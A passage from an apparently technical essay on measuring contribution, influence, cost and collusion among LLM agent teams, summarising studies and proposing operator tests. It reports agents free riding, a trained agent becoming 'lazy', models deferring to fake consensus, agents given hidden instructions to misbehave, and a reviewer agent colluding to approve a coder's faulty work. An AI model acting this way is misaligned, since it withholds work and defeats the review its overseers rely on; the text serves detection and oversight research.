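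A newer experiment suggests that contributions may have little to do with incentives. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) ran 3,950 games with five more recent models. Six players start with 40 units each and pay 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below the target of 120 (an equal share is 20 per player), everyone loses their remaining savings with probability p. When p is zero, savings are never at risk, so every contribution is wasted.

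In groups of identical copies, four of the five models paid about 20 each at every risk above zero, up to 100%. At zero risk, Claude Haiku 4.5 still paid 20.9 on average, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 20.0, Qwen3-235B 18.0 and Grok 4.20 37.4, while GPT-5.6 Luna paid nothing. When players were told that only their own cash mattered, Haiku's zero-risk payments fell to 0.3 and Gemini's to 1.4, but Grok's stayed at 36.7. When asked separately, Haiku, Gemini and Luna could usually identify which strategy paid more at a given risk, but they still contributed nearly the same amount at low and high risk.

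Failing to contribute can also be a habit. Qwen typically contributed 2 in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth. When Huynh and colleagues put one Qwen player among five Gemini players, the group reached its target in only 11 of 30 games, whereas all-Gemini groups always reached it. A fixed habit tied to the round number explains Qwen's behavior better than a response to incentives, although it looks like textbook free riding. Qwen skipped the last contribution just as often when the others' contributions would have been enough as when its own was needed. It did the same in all-Qwen groups, which nearly always missed the target.

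GPT-5.6 Luna's behaviour fits free riding better. With five Grok players, who habitually over-contribute, it contributed only 10.5 units. Haiku and Gemini also contributed less with Grok players, but mainly because they stopped once the pool was full, whereas Luna contributed less from the start.

Selection can reward low contributors, whatever the reason they contribute little. Players in the same game face the same risk, so whoever contributes less has a higher expected payoff than the rest, unless failure is certain to wipe out everyone's savings. Huynh and colleagues used the measured payoffs to simulate populations in which agents tend to copy higher earners. In a population of six, which is a single group, Qwen did best. At 90% risk, the groups that emerged reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for groups of models chosen at random. In a population of 30 with randomly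 mixed groups, Gemini did best at moderate and high risk. An operator who keeps whichever agent earns the most within its own small team may therefore end up favouring the one that contributes least.

### The lazy agent

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found behaviour closer to withheld work. They studied ReMA, in which two agents solve maths problems by taking turns. One plans and checks, and the other is supposed to calculate. Both use the same underlying model with different instructions, and training rewards every turn according to whether the final answer is right. After training, the calculating agent often returned a blank message or repeated what the planner had written. The researchers call such an agent "lazy".

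Researchers measured each agent's influence by blocking the model from attending to that agent's message and recording how much the model's predictions for the next message changed. Before training, both agents' messages substantially affected those predictions. During training, the calculating agent's effect fell almost to zero. Accuracy on a set of 500 problems fell from 75.0% to 74.4%, a loss of three problems. An instruction to avoid trivial replies restored some of the calculating agent's effect and raised accuracy to 75.6%, which suggests that the agent had some unused ability.

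Zhang and colleagues trace the habit of sending blank or copied messages to the training formula, which divides each turn's update by the number of turns in the run. If two runs reach the right answer, one in four turns and the other in eight, each turn of the shorter run gets twice the weight, so training reinforces the behavior in that run more strongly. Early in training, runs with blank or copied messages tend to be shorter, so these messages become more common.

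This explanation has a gap when both runs fail. The division makes the penalty on each turn of a short failure larger, so the bias should favour longer runs, but Zhang and colleagues write that training penalises shorter runs less. The experimental evidence is firmer, since putting the division back into their improved system lowered accuracy on a set of olympiad problems from 52.3% to 47.9%.

The improved system, Dr. MAMR, drops the division, rewards messages for their effect on later steps, and lets the calculating agent discard its earlier work and start again. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it averaged 58.4% over seven benchmarks. ReMA, the team with the lazy agent, averaged 52.0%, which was worse than the 55.1% of a single trained agent. Rewarding messages for their effect is risky, though, because a misleading message can change the next step as much as a helpful one.

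The lazy agent's behaviour is best described as a learned shortcut. It meets the three conditions, because the agent did less than it could and received the full reward. But Holmström's argument doesn't explain it, because nothing in the training penalized effort or diluted the agent's reward. A larger share of the reward would not have fixed the behaviour, but changing the formula helped.

### Loafing or conformity?

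In psychology, social loafing is people's tendency to try less hard in a group than alone. In 1979 Bibb Latané, Kipling Williams and Stephen Harkins asked people to shout as loudly as they could. A group may be quieter than the sum of its members just because they shout at slightly different moments, so in some trials each person shouted alone but believed that others were shouting too. People shouted at 82% of their solo intensity when they thought one other person was shouting, and at 74% when they thought five others were. Only a loss of effort could explain that drop, since nobody else was making any noise.

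*The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Shehata and Li, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for a similar effect. In 22,500 trials, a model had to find an identification code by connecting three facts in a system log, while the prompt suggested a wrong code. The prompt also named up to five fictitious AI auditors that it said would check the answer. Whenever it named two or more, it also claimed they had all agreed on the wrong code.

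Shehata and Li placed the task among texts from three benchmarks. When those texts were software bug reports, GPT-5.4 was right 100% of the time with no auditors, 97% with one, 23% with two, 30% with three and 37% with five. Claude's accuracy barely changed in any setting.

Accuracy collapsed when a claimed consensus first appeared in the prompt, then recovered slightly as the number of auditors grew. If the model had reduced its effort because others would check its work, accuracy should have started falling with one auditor and fallen further with more. With five auditors, GPT-5.4's written reasoning still cited much of the evidence for the right code, although most of its answers were wrong. In many cases, it probably did the work but deferred to the supposed majority. The experiment therefore mainly shows conformity, although Shehata and Li call the effect "cognitive loafing".

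One exception is that GPT-5.4's accuracy on texts from multi-turn conversations fell from 98% to 25% when the prompt named a single auditor without claiming a consensus. The model adopted the wrong code in only 7% of these trials, so conformity can't explain most of the drop, but loafing might.

The same experiment gives a reason not to judge effort by the length or detail of a trace. When the texts came from a third benchmark and there were no auditors, GPT-5.4 showed almost none of its reasoning but was right every time, so an operator who equated visible reasoning with work would have wrongly concluded that it did nothing.

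### Whether teammates notice

Teammates seem well placed to act as Alchian and Demsetz's monitor, since they see one another's work as it happens. Heo, Kim and Suh (2026) tested this in *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, using a cooking game with four agents, all running GPT-5.4 mini. In three quarters of the 720 episodes, hidden instructions made one agent misbehave in about 30% of its actions. The researchers recorded how often a teammate blamed that agent by name, and how often a single message both blamed it and described what had gone wrong.

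| Misbehaviour | Named the culprit | Also described the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Promised one thing and did another | 90% | 61% |
| Took over teammates' jobs | 88% | 54% |
| Left ingredients in inconvenient places | 97% | 31% |

The culprit's instructions never changed, so the team could recover only by working around it. Teams recovered most clearly when the culprit broke promises and hardly at all when it misplaced ingredients, even though that was when they named it most often. An agent that finds an ingredient missing can't easily tell that a teammate put it on the wrong table several steps earlier. In 64 of the 90 analysed episodes with misplaced ingredients, a teammate repeated a request without adding new information.

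Heo and colleagues also told some teams to identify who was causing a breakdown and address that agent directly. In teams where an agent misplaced ingredients, this stricter instruction raised average output from 2.7 soups to 4.8. In teams with no culprit, it lowered output from 8.0 soups to 5.0, because agents treated ordinary delays as someone's fault and interrupted one another. At these rates, the instruction increases average output across all teams only if more than about 59% of them contain an agent that misplaces ingredients.

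None of these agents was told to free ride. The one that broke its promises comes closest, but it left contradictions that its teammates could see immediately. An agent that quietly does the minimum leaves fewer signs, so these naming rates probably overstate how often teammates would identify a free rider.

### Changing the reward

Holmström's theorem covers rules based only on total output. An operator who can rerun the team without one of its agents can also see how the team does without that agent, and can use this in training. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea, a form of difference reward, to a thinker that writes out an approach to a maths problem and a solver that gives the answer. The method, CCPO, rewards the thinker with the team's score minus the score the solver gets alone. The thinker gets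 nothing if the solver is right with or without its help, and a negative reward if the solver is right alone but wrong after reading the thinker's approach.

With four small models, CCPO beat a shared reward by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points on 500 maths problems, or 5 to 11 extra correct answers. Other results were mixed. On one set of competition problems, a Llama model improved from 25% to 35%, while a Qwen model fell from 57.5% to 45%. Under a different training algorithm, an Olmo model scored 84.4% on the 500 problems with CCPO, against 87.0% with the shared reward. Each result comes from a single run, and CCPO used more computation.

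Small gains roughly fit the theory. Li and colleagues prove that their signal, like Ben-Gal and Tong's, affects only the noise in training, not its average direction. After training with CCPO, removing the thinker lowered the scores of three of the teams by 1.4 to 4.6 points, so the thinker was useful. But finding out whether CCPO had reduced free riding would require the same test on teams trained with a shared reward.

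CCPO also gives zero credit both to a thinker that wrote nothing and to one that did a lot of work the solver didn't need. It can't treat the solver the same way, because without the solver there is no answer to score. Li and colleagues instead base the solver's signal on the team's score and the solver's own.

Another approach is to redesign the public goods game. Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Contributes!*, have agents answer in sequence and reward each one by

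R(i) = −cost(i) + (ρ/n) C − P [if C < B] + γ c(i) C / B

C is the score of the final answer, B is the score needed for success, and P is a penalty applied to every agent if C is below B. The factor ρ sets the size of the reward that the n agents share for the result. The last term is a bonus that depends on c(i), an evaluator's score for the agent's own output. Liang and colleagues prove that if ρ, γ and P are large enough, exactly one equilibrium remains an equilibrium at every point in the sequence, and that in it every agent contributes and the team succeeds.

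One condition of the proof is that ρ/n exceeds the highest marginal cost of effort, so an agent's share of the common reward must already cover the cost of trying harder. In the four-agent example, a worker's share of what it adds is 2.5 and its cost is 4, so the operator would have to multiply the shared reward by more than 1.6 before adding any bonus. That is easy when the reward is a training score, but an operator paying real money would need funds from outside the team, as Holmström's theorem suggests.

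Liang and colleagues tested the mechanism, called MAC-SPGG, with three small models, each of which saw only the previous model's answer. The mechanism raised accuracy from 79% to 93% on school maths problems and from 72% to 78% on a test of general knowledge. Without it, the team did worse on the maths than one of its members, Qwen3-8B, which scored 89% alone. But the tests measured accuracy and did not measure effort. The training adjusted a controller that chooses each model's settings, and better settings could produce the same gain even if no agent had been withholding effort.

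### A test for free riding

An operator can distinguish free riding from redundancy and inability by combining three measurements: what the agent contributes, what it can do when the result depends on it, and what a reference agent contributes in its place. Suppose the operator suspects the reviewer R of approving programs without reading them. The operator collects 100 programs and plants one fault in each of 50. The operator leaves the other 50 clean to catch a reviewer that rejects everything.

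First, the operator runs the team with and without R and counts how many more faults get through when R is absent. Next, the operator has R review the same programs alone, with the same information and tools, and tells R that only its verdict decides the score. Finally, the operator replaces R in the team with another reviewer of similar ability, known to check programs thoroughly, and repeats the first measurement. The table shows invented results for R under three explanations.

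| Explanation | Faults stopped by having R in the team | Faults R finds alone | Faults stopped by having the reference reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free riding | 5 | 40 | 42 |
| Inability | 5 | 6 | 42 |
| Redundancy, or nothing useful to do | 5 | 40 | 5 |

In the last row, the team gains little no matter who does the job. The operator can check how many faults R reported while working in the team. If R reported 40 and another reviewer had caught the same ones, R was redundant. If R reported five, it may never have received most of the programs, or it may have been slacking without hurting the team's results.

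The reference reviewer should not be much stronger than R, or R's inability will look like free riding. The operator should also repeat the runs, since chance alone could produce a gap of a few faults.

Results like those in the first row could also come from conformity or a learned shortcut. To test for conformity, the operator can leave R in the team but delete any message saying others have approved the program. If R now finds 40 faults, it was deferring to the others' approval. To test for a learned shortcut, the operator can replace R with an earlier version of the same model. If that version finds 40, later training probably introduced the shortcut.

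The remaining condition, a share in the reward, is usually easy to check from the system's rules. R meets it if training gives R the team's score, or if the operator keeps or copies every member of a successful team. The operator should also run the same test on agents with high contribution scores. C would show signs of withholding effort if a reference coder of similar ability raised the team's score from 80 to 90.

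## Influence, and costs shifted onto other agents

A free rider does too little, but another kind of agent changes nearly everything its teammates do without improving the result. In the database run, R's comments made C rewrite the program three times, and the fourth version was as wrong as the first. An agent's influence is the degree to which its behaviour changes what other agents do or what the system produces. To measure it, an operator compares what happened with what would have happened if the agent had acted differently or been absent.

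Influence does not measure quality. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) tests whether a language model depends on a piece of text by removing the text, keeping everything else the same and sampling four new answers. The test ignores whether the answers are correct, but it counts a text as influential only if the model ends up with the answer that the text argued for. Suppose a reviewer's mistaken objection makes C look again and find a different, real bug. The test would count the objection as having no influence, although it changed the program. An operator studying a team should count any substantial change in what the other agents do as influence.

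### A lot of influence, little improvement

In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own over three rounds. In a control condition, each copy had the same number of rounds but reread only its own answers, so any difference between the two conditions is due to the other agents rather than extra time to think.

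| Measure | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after debate, minus the initial majority vote (points) | +1.2 | +0.5 | +1.2 |
| Unanimous wrong answers, debate minus control (points) | +3.1 | +7.4 | +3.6 |
| Changed answers already settled before any reasoning, debate | 65.4% | 52.4% | 48.5% |
| Changed answers already settled before any reasoning, control | 22.3% | 35.4% | 12.6% |

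Debate made agreement on wrong answers more common in all three models and hardly improved accuracy. Llama's gain is too small to distinguish from zero. When a group split two to one and later agreed, it settled on the initial majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time, whether or not that answer was right.

For the last two rows, the researchers interrupted agents that were about to change their minds and made each one answer immediately after reading the messages, before it had written any reasoning. In about half to two thirds of the debate cases, the agent already gave its eventual answer. An operator who reads the trace may therefore attribute a decision to the agent's written reasoning when a teammate's message had already settled it.

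Agreement after debate is also weak evidence. If the correlation between three agents' successes and failures is ρ, the agents are equivalent to 3/(1 + 2ρ) independent voters. On questions where the agents initially disagreed, they were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 in the control. Three reviewers who have read one another's approvals may therefore offer little more assurance than one.

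Some of an agent's influence comes from how the operator describes it. Batra and colleagues found that a stated track record changed a reader's preferences more than a professor's title did, and that an agent described as a professor with a poor record had less influence than an agent with no description.

### Comparing the other agents' choices

The measure in Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, is a common starting point. For agent k, it is

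influence(k) = Σ D_KL[ p(a_j | a_k, s_j) ‖ p(a_j | s_j) ]

The sum runs over every other agent j. The first distribution gives the probability of each action j might take, given what j observes (s_j) and what k actually did (a_k). The second averages j's probabilities over all the actions k could have taken, weighted by how likely k was to take them. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart:

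D_KL[p ‖ q] = Σ p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) )

Suppose C rewrites its program 90% of the time when R asks for changes and 10% of the time when R approves. If R asks for changes on half of all programs, C rewrites 50% of programs overall. A request for changes then has an influence of 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 bits. If R asks for changes on 90% of programs, C rewrites 82% overall, and the influence of each request falls to 0.04 bits. If R always asks for changes, its influence is zero, although its requests cause C to rewrite nearly every program.

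Like the training method COMA, the formula compares R's action with what R usually does. Jaques and colleagues describe the second distribution as what j would do if it did not consider k, but ignoring k is not the same as k being absent. To measure the effect of R's presence, the operator has to run the team without R.

The measure served as an extra reward for agents in two games in which players collect apples and can gain in the short term by not cooperating. Groups with the extra reward collected more in total. In one game, an agent learned to move only when going after an apple, so its movements revealed apples that a teammate couldn't see.

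Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may influence others in uncooperative ways, but argue that messages avoid the problem because a listener trained only on its own game reward will learn to ignore messages that don't help it. This holds only if the listener has learned from the consequences of listening. General-purpose language models usually join a team without such training, and the debating models moved towards shared errors.

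For language models, *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) samples several alternative messages from the same agent at the same point, substitutes each one and lets the later agents continue. It defines influence as the mutual information I(J; Y | h), which is how much knowing the message used (J) reduces uncertainty about what the later agents write (Y), given what the agent had read (h).

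Suppose R could make any of four equally likely comments about style, each leading C to write a different program. Knowing the comment identifies the program, so R's influence is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If all four programs delete the wrong customers, R's comment has no effect on success, and the mutual information between the comment and the score is zero. Chen, Sun and colleagues prove that influence on the score can never exceed influence on the text in a system like this, where the grader scores only the final output. Influence on the text can easily exceed influence on the score, so an operator has to measure influence and contribution separately.

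Replay gives an unbiased result only if the trace records everything that affects the later agents, including tool results, stored memories and decisions about who acts next. Restoring the messages doesn't undo changes an agent has already made to an outside database.

### Measuring influence inside the model

An operator with access to a model's weights can also estimate influence from gradients. Here, a gradient measures how fast the probability of agent v's output would change if the numbers representing the tokens in agent u's message changed slightly. *GBC* (Yang, Alrabah and colleagues, 2026) combines the gradients for all the tokens in u's message into one weight for the link from u to v. By default, it keeps only the strongest link into each output and follows these links back from an error. GPT-4 then uses the resulting paths to rewrite the agents' instructions.

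One test used MultiWOZ, a set of conversations about travel and bookings. Before the changes, a team running Qwen-3-32B correctly recorded everything the user wanted on 28.9% of turns. The best version of the method raised this to 54.4%, compared with 44.4% for a single agent. On the retail tasks in τ-bench, which tests customer service with tools, the team's score rose from 13.0% to 24.3%, just above the single agent's 22.6%. But the version that worked best for Qwen on MultiWOZ cut a Llama team's rate of fully successful conversations there from 57% to 7%.

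These results are indirect evidence that the links identify influence. GPT-4 also saw the correct answers to the training tasks, and the comparisons with a single agent and the unimproved team don't show how well it would have done with the same answers and randomly chosen links. Yang, Alrabah and colleagues also checked whether the paths included the worker responsible for the conversation's subject, such as the hotel worker in a conversation about hotels, but a worker can be relevant without having changed anyone's behaviour. Gradients describe the effects of small changes, so they may poorly predict what would happen if a whole message were removed.

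Blocking attention, the method that showed the lazy agent's effect falling almost to zero, has a different limitation because it doesn't stop all influence in every model. When Batra and colleagues blocked every attention path from the peers' messages, their influence disappeared in Llama and Gemma. In Qwen3.5-9B, a fifth of it remained because most of that model's layers carry earlier text forward by another route.

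### Who drove a crash, and when

An operator may also want to know which agents drove a rare disaster and when the danger built up. In *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026) studied simulations of an economy, a financial market and a social network. In each, an extreme event occurs when a measure of risk crosses a threshold set by experts. In the market, this measure is the estimated variance of errors in forecasting the index's returns.

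The method calculates a Shapley value for each action instead of each agent, so ten agents acting over 30 steps make 300 players. To leave an action out, the simulation replaces it with one that an expert has marked as safe. An agent's share of the risk is the sum of its action scores, and a step's share is the sum of all the scores at that step. The method estimates the values from 1,000 samples, and in small test cases these estimates usually came very close to the exact values.

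The scores were tested by replacing the ten highest-scoring actions and measuring how far the final risk fell. The table gives the average percentage fall across five language models. Agent Tracer is an earlier method that also uses counterfactuals.

| Simulation | Shapley | Agent Tracer | Model reading the log | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 36.8 | 14.1 | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| Financial market | 60.2 | 42.6 | −0.9 | 1.7 |
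| Social network | 21.8 | 22.1 | 7.3 | 6.9 |

Asking a model to find the dangerous actions from the log was about as useful as choosing them at random. The Shapley method did much better, although it had a built-in advantage because the test replaced actions with the same safe ones used to calculate its scores. Each result also comes from only five runs per model.

In the economy simulation, contributions reached 90% of the danger threshold with an average of 46% to 79% of the run remaining, depending on the model. In the social network simulation, they reached that level almost at the moment of the event. An operator who examined only the last few steps before the economic crisis would have missed most of its origins.

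When the method replaces one agent's action, it replays the other agents' actions unchanged, so it misses how the first agent influenced them. Suppose A's panic sale prompts B to sell. Replacing A's sale leaves B's sale in place, so the calculation attributes B's sale to B alone. The scores show whose actions pushed the market towards a crash, but to find out whether A's sale led to B's, an operator must replace A's sale and let B decide again.

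### What an agent costs its teammates

An agent that changes what others do can also change what they spend. Its imposed cost is

imposed cost(i) = Σ [ cost of j with i present − cost of j with i absent ]

where the sum runs over every agent j other than i. Suppose the full team of P, C and R uses an average of 160,000 tokens per task, and the team without P uses 100,000.

| Agent | Tokens without P | Tokens with P | Change |
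|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 10,000 | +10,000 |
| C | 80,000 | 115,000 | +35,000 |
| R | 20,000 | 35,000 | +15,000 |
| Team | 100,000 | 160,000 | +60,000 |

P uses 10,000 tokens per task and causes the other agents to use 50,000 more. Adding P raises the score from 60 to 80, so over 100 tasks the team uses an extra 6 million tokens and gets 20 more successes, or 300,000 tokens for each extra success. An operator who counted only P's own tokens would calculate 50,000 for each extra success.

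Imposed cost can be negative. The agent that found a hidden dependency in the Fermat project may have saved its teammates months of work.

*POIROT* (2026) describes a system in which the agents of a failed team investigate the failure themselves. Every time one agent questions another, the software runs the questioned agent's entire history through the model again, so the extra token use falls on the agent being questioned. In a team of twelve agents that analyse stocks, questioning and voting used 150,000 to 300,000 tokens per agent, depending on how often the others consulted it. This phase of the investigation used the most tokens and added the least accuracy.

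### Delegation and cost shifting

Assigning work always imposes costs, so a large imposed cost doesn't show misconduct. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) treats the cost of coordinating agents as an internal transaction cost, like a company's spending on meetings and paperwork, to be weighed against the gains from specialisation. P's 50,000 tokens may be justified if the plan leads C to write better programs.

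An agent shifts costs when it causes other agents to bear costs that are not recorded against it. For example, P might use 10,000 tokens on a plan that causes C and R to use 50,000. If the operator charges P with only the 10,000, P is shifting the 50,000 onto C and R, even if the plan is worth it. If the operator also attributes the 50,000 to P's plan, the cost is visible, though it may still be wasteful.

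*Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026) provides a test the operator can use to decide whether P's work is wasteful. Resource use is unjustified if a feasible alternative would achieve at least as good a result with fewer resources, or a better result with no more. If C could write its own plan and the team would still score 80 with 130,000 tokens, P's work would fail the test.

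Delegation is legitimate if the agent has authority to assign the work, the resulting resource use is recorded in its account, and no feasible alternative is better for the team. Suppose agent P has already found the files that agent C needs to edit. Listing them would take P 1,000 tokens, but P leaves them out and C spends 15,000 searching. P uses 1,000 fewer tokens, while the team uses 14,000 more. An operator who rewards agents for low token use would be rewarding P for leaving out the list.

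Token counts can also make good delegation look bad. If P's model costs $10 per million tokens and C's costs $1, a job that takes P 5,000 tokens costs 5 cents, while C can use 20,000 tokens on the same job for 2 cents. The operator should compare dollar costs as well as token counts.

### Costs that token counts miss

The delay an agent causes is the difference between the team's finishing time with and without that agent. Adding up everyone's working time would overstate the delay, because agents work in parallel. If two agents need 10 and 6 minutes and a third adds 3 minutes to the shorter job, the team still finishes in 10 minutes. The links in a trace show which jobs have to wait for others.

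Rework is work on output that the team later discards or undoes. The operator can count the tokens used to produce discarded versions, then rerun the task without the request that caused the rewriting. Counting versions alone is not enough, because rewriting that fixes a bug is useful.

Measuring a risk requires estimating both the probability and the size of the loss. If an untested command adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying data worth $50,000, it adds an expected cost of $50. Liu and Li recommend recording risk separately, because an agent's token use is a poor indicator of how much damage it could do. The operator can estimate the probability by running the agent many times on a copy of the system, but rare failures take many runs to detect. If nothing goes wrong in 300 runs, the true rate could still be about 1%. The operator should also record whose account and permissions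 the command used, since one agent may get another to take the risk.

To measure misplaced blame, the operator can compare the blame assigned in log reviews with the results of reruns. Suppose log reviewers blame C for 30 of 50 failures, but when the operator reruns those 30 with C's work corrected and the plan and comments unchanged, only 12 succeed. The other 18 need a closer look before the operator retrains or replaces C. Some may have had two errors that were each enough to cause the failure, in which case C was partly at fault.

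The imposed-cost formula leaves out harm to outside parties because it sums only over agents. The operator can add harms to the people and organisations affected, such as minutes that human reviewers spend on corrections, customer records that the team changed without permission, or refunds. Liu and Li point out that current evaluations don't track whether savings on AI costs move work to human reviewers. For example, a team that halves its token bill by skipping tests may be leaving the testing to a person.

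### A ledger for influence and cost

An agent's influence on a result, or on another agent's behaviour, is unaccountable if

1. the result or behaviour would have been different had the agent acted differently or been absent, and
2. nobody has traced that difference to the agent, or the operator's accounts assign its costs or blame to others.

C will always spend the tokens for work that P assigns, so the second condition is about whether the accounts connect that spending to P's plan. If they do, P's influence is accountable. Helpful influence can be unaccountable too, as when an agent's warning saves a project and nobody records who gave it.

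An operator can keep a ledger with one row per agent. The example below uses invented figures for influence and cost. Influence is the percentage of tasks on which the agent's presence substantially changed a teammate's output, beyond the variation between repeated runs. Credit received is what the operator's scheme gave the agent, here its Shapley value. Costs are in tokens per task.

| Agent | Influence | Credit received | Own cost | Imposed cost |
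|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80% | 11.67 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| C | 90% | 61.67 | 115,000 | 35,000 |
| R | 60% | 6.67 | 35,000 | 45,000 |

The imposed costs overlap, as leave-one-out values do, because C does some of its rewriting only when it has both a plan from P and comments from R. The operator therefore can't add up the last column to get the total. Shapley values for token use would divide the total exactly.

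R is the first agent to investigate. It uses 35,000 tokens and causes C to use another 45,000, while raising the score from 70 to 80. That is 800,000 tokens for each extra success, compared with 300,000 for P. The next step is to read R's comments and check whether those that lead to the most token use are the ones that fix bugs.

If an agent has high credit but almost no influence or own cost, that is a reason to run the test for free riding. An agent with a high own cost and little credit may be wasteful, or it may be doing work that another agent created, as C was in the database run. High influence with no credit could come from good advice or from unauthorised steering, and the operator has to read the messages to tell which. Each important outcome needs its own credit column, as the medical audit showed.

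### An honest orchestrator that looks guilty

Suppose an orchestrator, O, divides large jobs among five workers, does this well, and has no hidden aim. Its row in the ledger, again with invented figures, would still look very bad.

| Agent | Influence | Credit received | Own cost | Imposed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | 100% | 40 | 5,000 | 195,000 |

O controls all the other agents, receives a lot of credit and does little of the work itself. But the workers in this team do nothing until O gives them a task, so without O they would spend nothing. The formula therefore counts all their work as a cost that O imposed.

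The remedy is to replace O with a reference orchestrator of similar ability while keeping the workers and tasks the same. Lu and colleagues found that teams needed an orchestrator, but that it mattered little which of two models filled the role. Costs may follow a similar pattern.

| Orchestrator | Team's score | Workers' tokens |
|---|---|---|
| O | 75 | 195,000 |
| Reference, if O assigns work well | 74 | 190,000 |
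| Reference, if O assigns needless work | 75 | 110,000 |

In the first case, O's assignments used 5,000 more tokens than the reference's and the score is about the same, so the operator has no reason to suspect O. In the second case, they used 85,000 more tokens with no gain, which needs an explanation.

The reference could share O's bad habits, so the operator should also test individual assignments. Zhang notes that researchers have done little work on assigning credit to an orchestrator's decisions, including the decision to create new agents. The operator could choose 40 helpers that O created and replay the task with and without each one. If the team does just as well without the helper in 30 of those 40 tests, O is creating unnecessary work, whatever its reasons.

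## Collusion and how it is detected

The tests so far examine one agent at a time, but some harm comes from two agents acting together. Suppose that reviewer R catches the faults in most coders' work but approves nearly everything that coder C writes. Examined separately, C appears to make ordinary mistakes and R appears to miss a few, but together they let C's faults reach users.

Collusion occurs when some of the agents, called a coalition, coordinate towards an aim that conflicts with the system's intended objective. They might approve each other's faulty work, keep the easy tasks for themselves or inflate each other's credit. As with withheld effort, "aim" can describe behaviour rather than motives. In this sense, a coalition has an aim if its members keep steering towards the same outcome when circumstances change.

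### Coordination, shared blind spots and shared mistakes

Agents on a team are supposed to coordinate, and they may have good reasons to do it in private. If C asks R to review the database code first because other work depends on it, this harms no one. An agreement is collusion only if it works against what the operator wants from the system.

Foxabbott and colleagues proposed in 2023 that agents collude if they act in a way that benefits each of them at the expense of at least one other agent. They left out secrecy and intention because the harm is the same without them. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, object that this definition requires knowing how much each agent values each outcome, which nobody knows for a language model. It also leaves out harm to outsiders, such as Hugging Face in the July 2026 incident.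 In their own definition, a group of agents colludes if

1. its members have communicated, directly or through other agents,
2. each of them takes an action that the operator counts as harmful, and
3. each of them would have acted differently without some of that communication.

Rose and colleagues drop the third condition in their experiments because checking it requires reruns. An operator who can rerun the team should keep the condition, because agents often fail together without colluding.

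Agents most often make the same mistakes because they are copies of one model. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) had copies of a model watch a teammate and infer hidden facts about it, such as which convention it was following. Claude Opus 5.5 was wrong 11% of the time. All three copies were wrong about the same teammate 9% of the time, compared with 0.15% if their errors had been independent. With the weaker GPT-5.4-mini, the error rate was 32% and all three copies were wrong 16% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 made far fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them were common to all three copies.

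Different models share errors too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and more accurate models agreed more often. Ordinary conversation can make agents' results more correlated. In *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026), agents that debated or passed answers along a chain were often more likely to succeed or fail together than agents that worked separately. So a mistake shared by two agents that have talked to each other is weak evidence of collusion.

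Agents can also make the same mistake without colluding, because someone gave them the same wrong information. If P tells both C and R in its plan to match customers by surname, R will approve a program that deletes the wrong customers.

Reruns can help tell these cases apart. Suppose R reviews ten faulty programs from each of ten coders, including C. It catches eight of the ten from each of the other coders but only two of C's. C and R run on the same model, and the other coders run on different ones. The operator makes three separate changes, and after each one has the agent in R's role review C's ten programs again. The table shows invented results.

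| Explanation | Faults caught without messages from C | With R's role on a different model | With a corrected specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collusion through messages | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Shared blind spot | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Shared wrong specification | 2 | 2 | 8 |

The first row could also result from an honest mistake, such as C telling R that the programs had passed their tests when they hadn't. The rerun would show that C's messages caused R to miss the faults, but the operator would still have to find out whether the messages served an aim that conflicts with the system's objective.

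### Why individual scores can miss a coalition

In the last example, R catches 74 of 100 faults, against the 80 it would catch if it treated C like everyone else. C writes as many faulty programs as any other coder. Neither figure would attract much attention. But R catches only two of C's ten faults, which is suspicious because a reviewer that catches 80% of faults would catch two or fewer out of ten only about once in 13,000 tries.

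Removing or replacing agents one at a time can miss collusion entirely. Suppose five reviewers decide by majority vote and four of them collude to approve a faulty program. If the operator replaces any one of the four with an honest reviewer, three approvals remain and the program still passes. Each colluder's measured effect is therefore zero, as it was for the three agents that gave the same correct answer. Replacing two colluders at once leaves only two approvals, so the program is rejected.

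The obvious remedy is to score groups, but a team of 1,000 has 499,500 pairs to score. If everyone were honest, and an operator had ten faults to check for each pair, about 39 pairs would still look as bad as C and R by chance.

### Measuring collusion by regret

To measure what a coalition gains, an operator needs to know what the agents could have achieved otherwise. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses three exercises that make this possible. In one, agents with different skills each claim a software ticket. In another, hospital departments schedule patients and share supplies. In the third, agents arrange meetings. The agents exchange messages for several rounds and then make their choices, with the shared objective of maximizing the total reward. Because every choice has a known reward, the researchers can calculate the result of a different choice without running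 the agents again.

An agent's regret is the gap between the reward it obtained and the best it could have obtained while everyone else's choices stayed the same:

regret(i) = max r(i; a, others' choices) − r(i; actual choice, others' choices)

The maximum is over every action a that agent i could have taken. The measure of the coalition's success is then

coalition advantage = mean regret of the other agents − mean regret of the coalition

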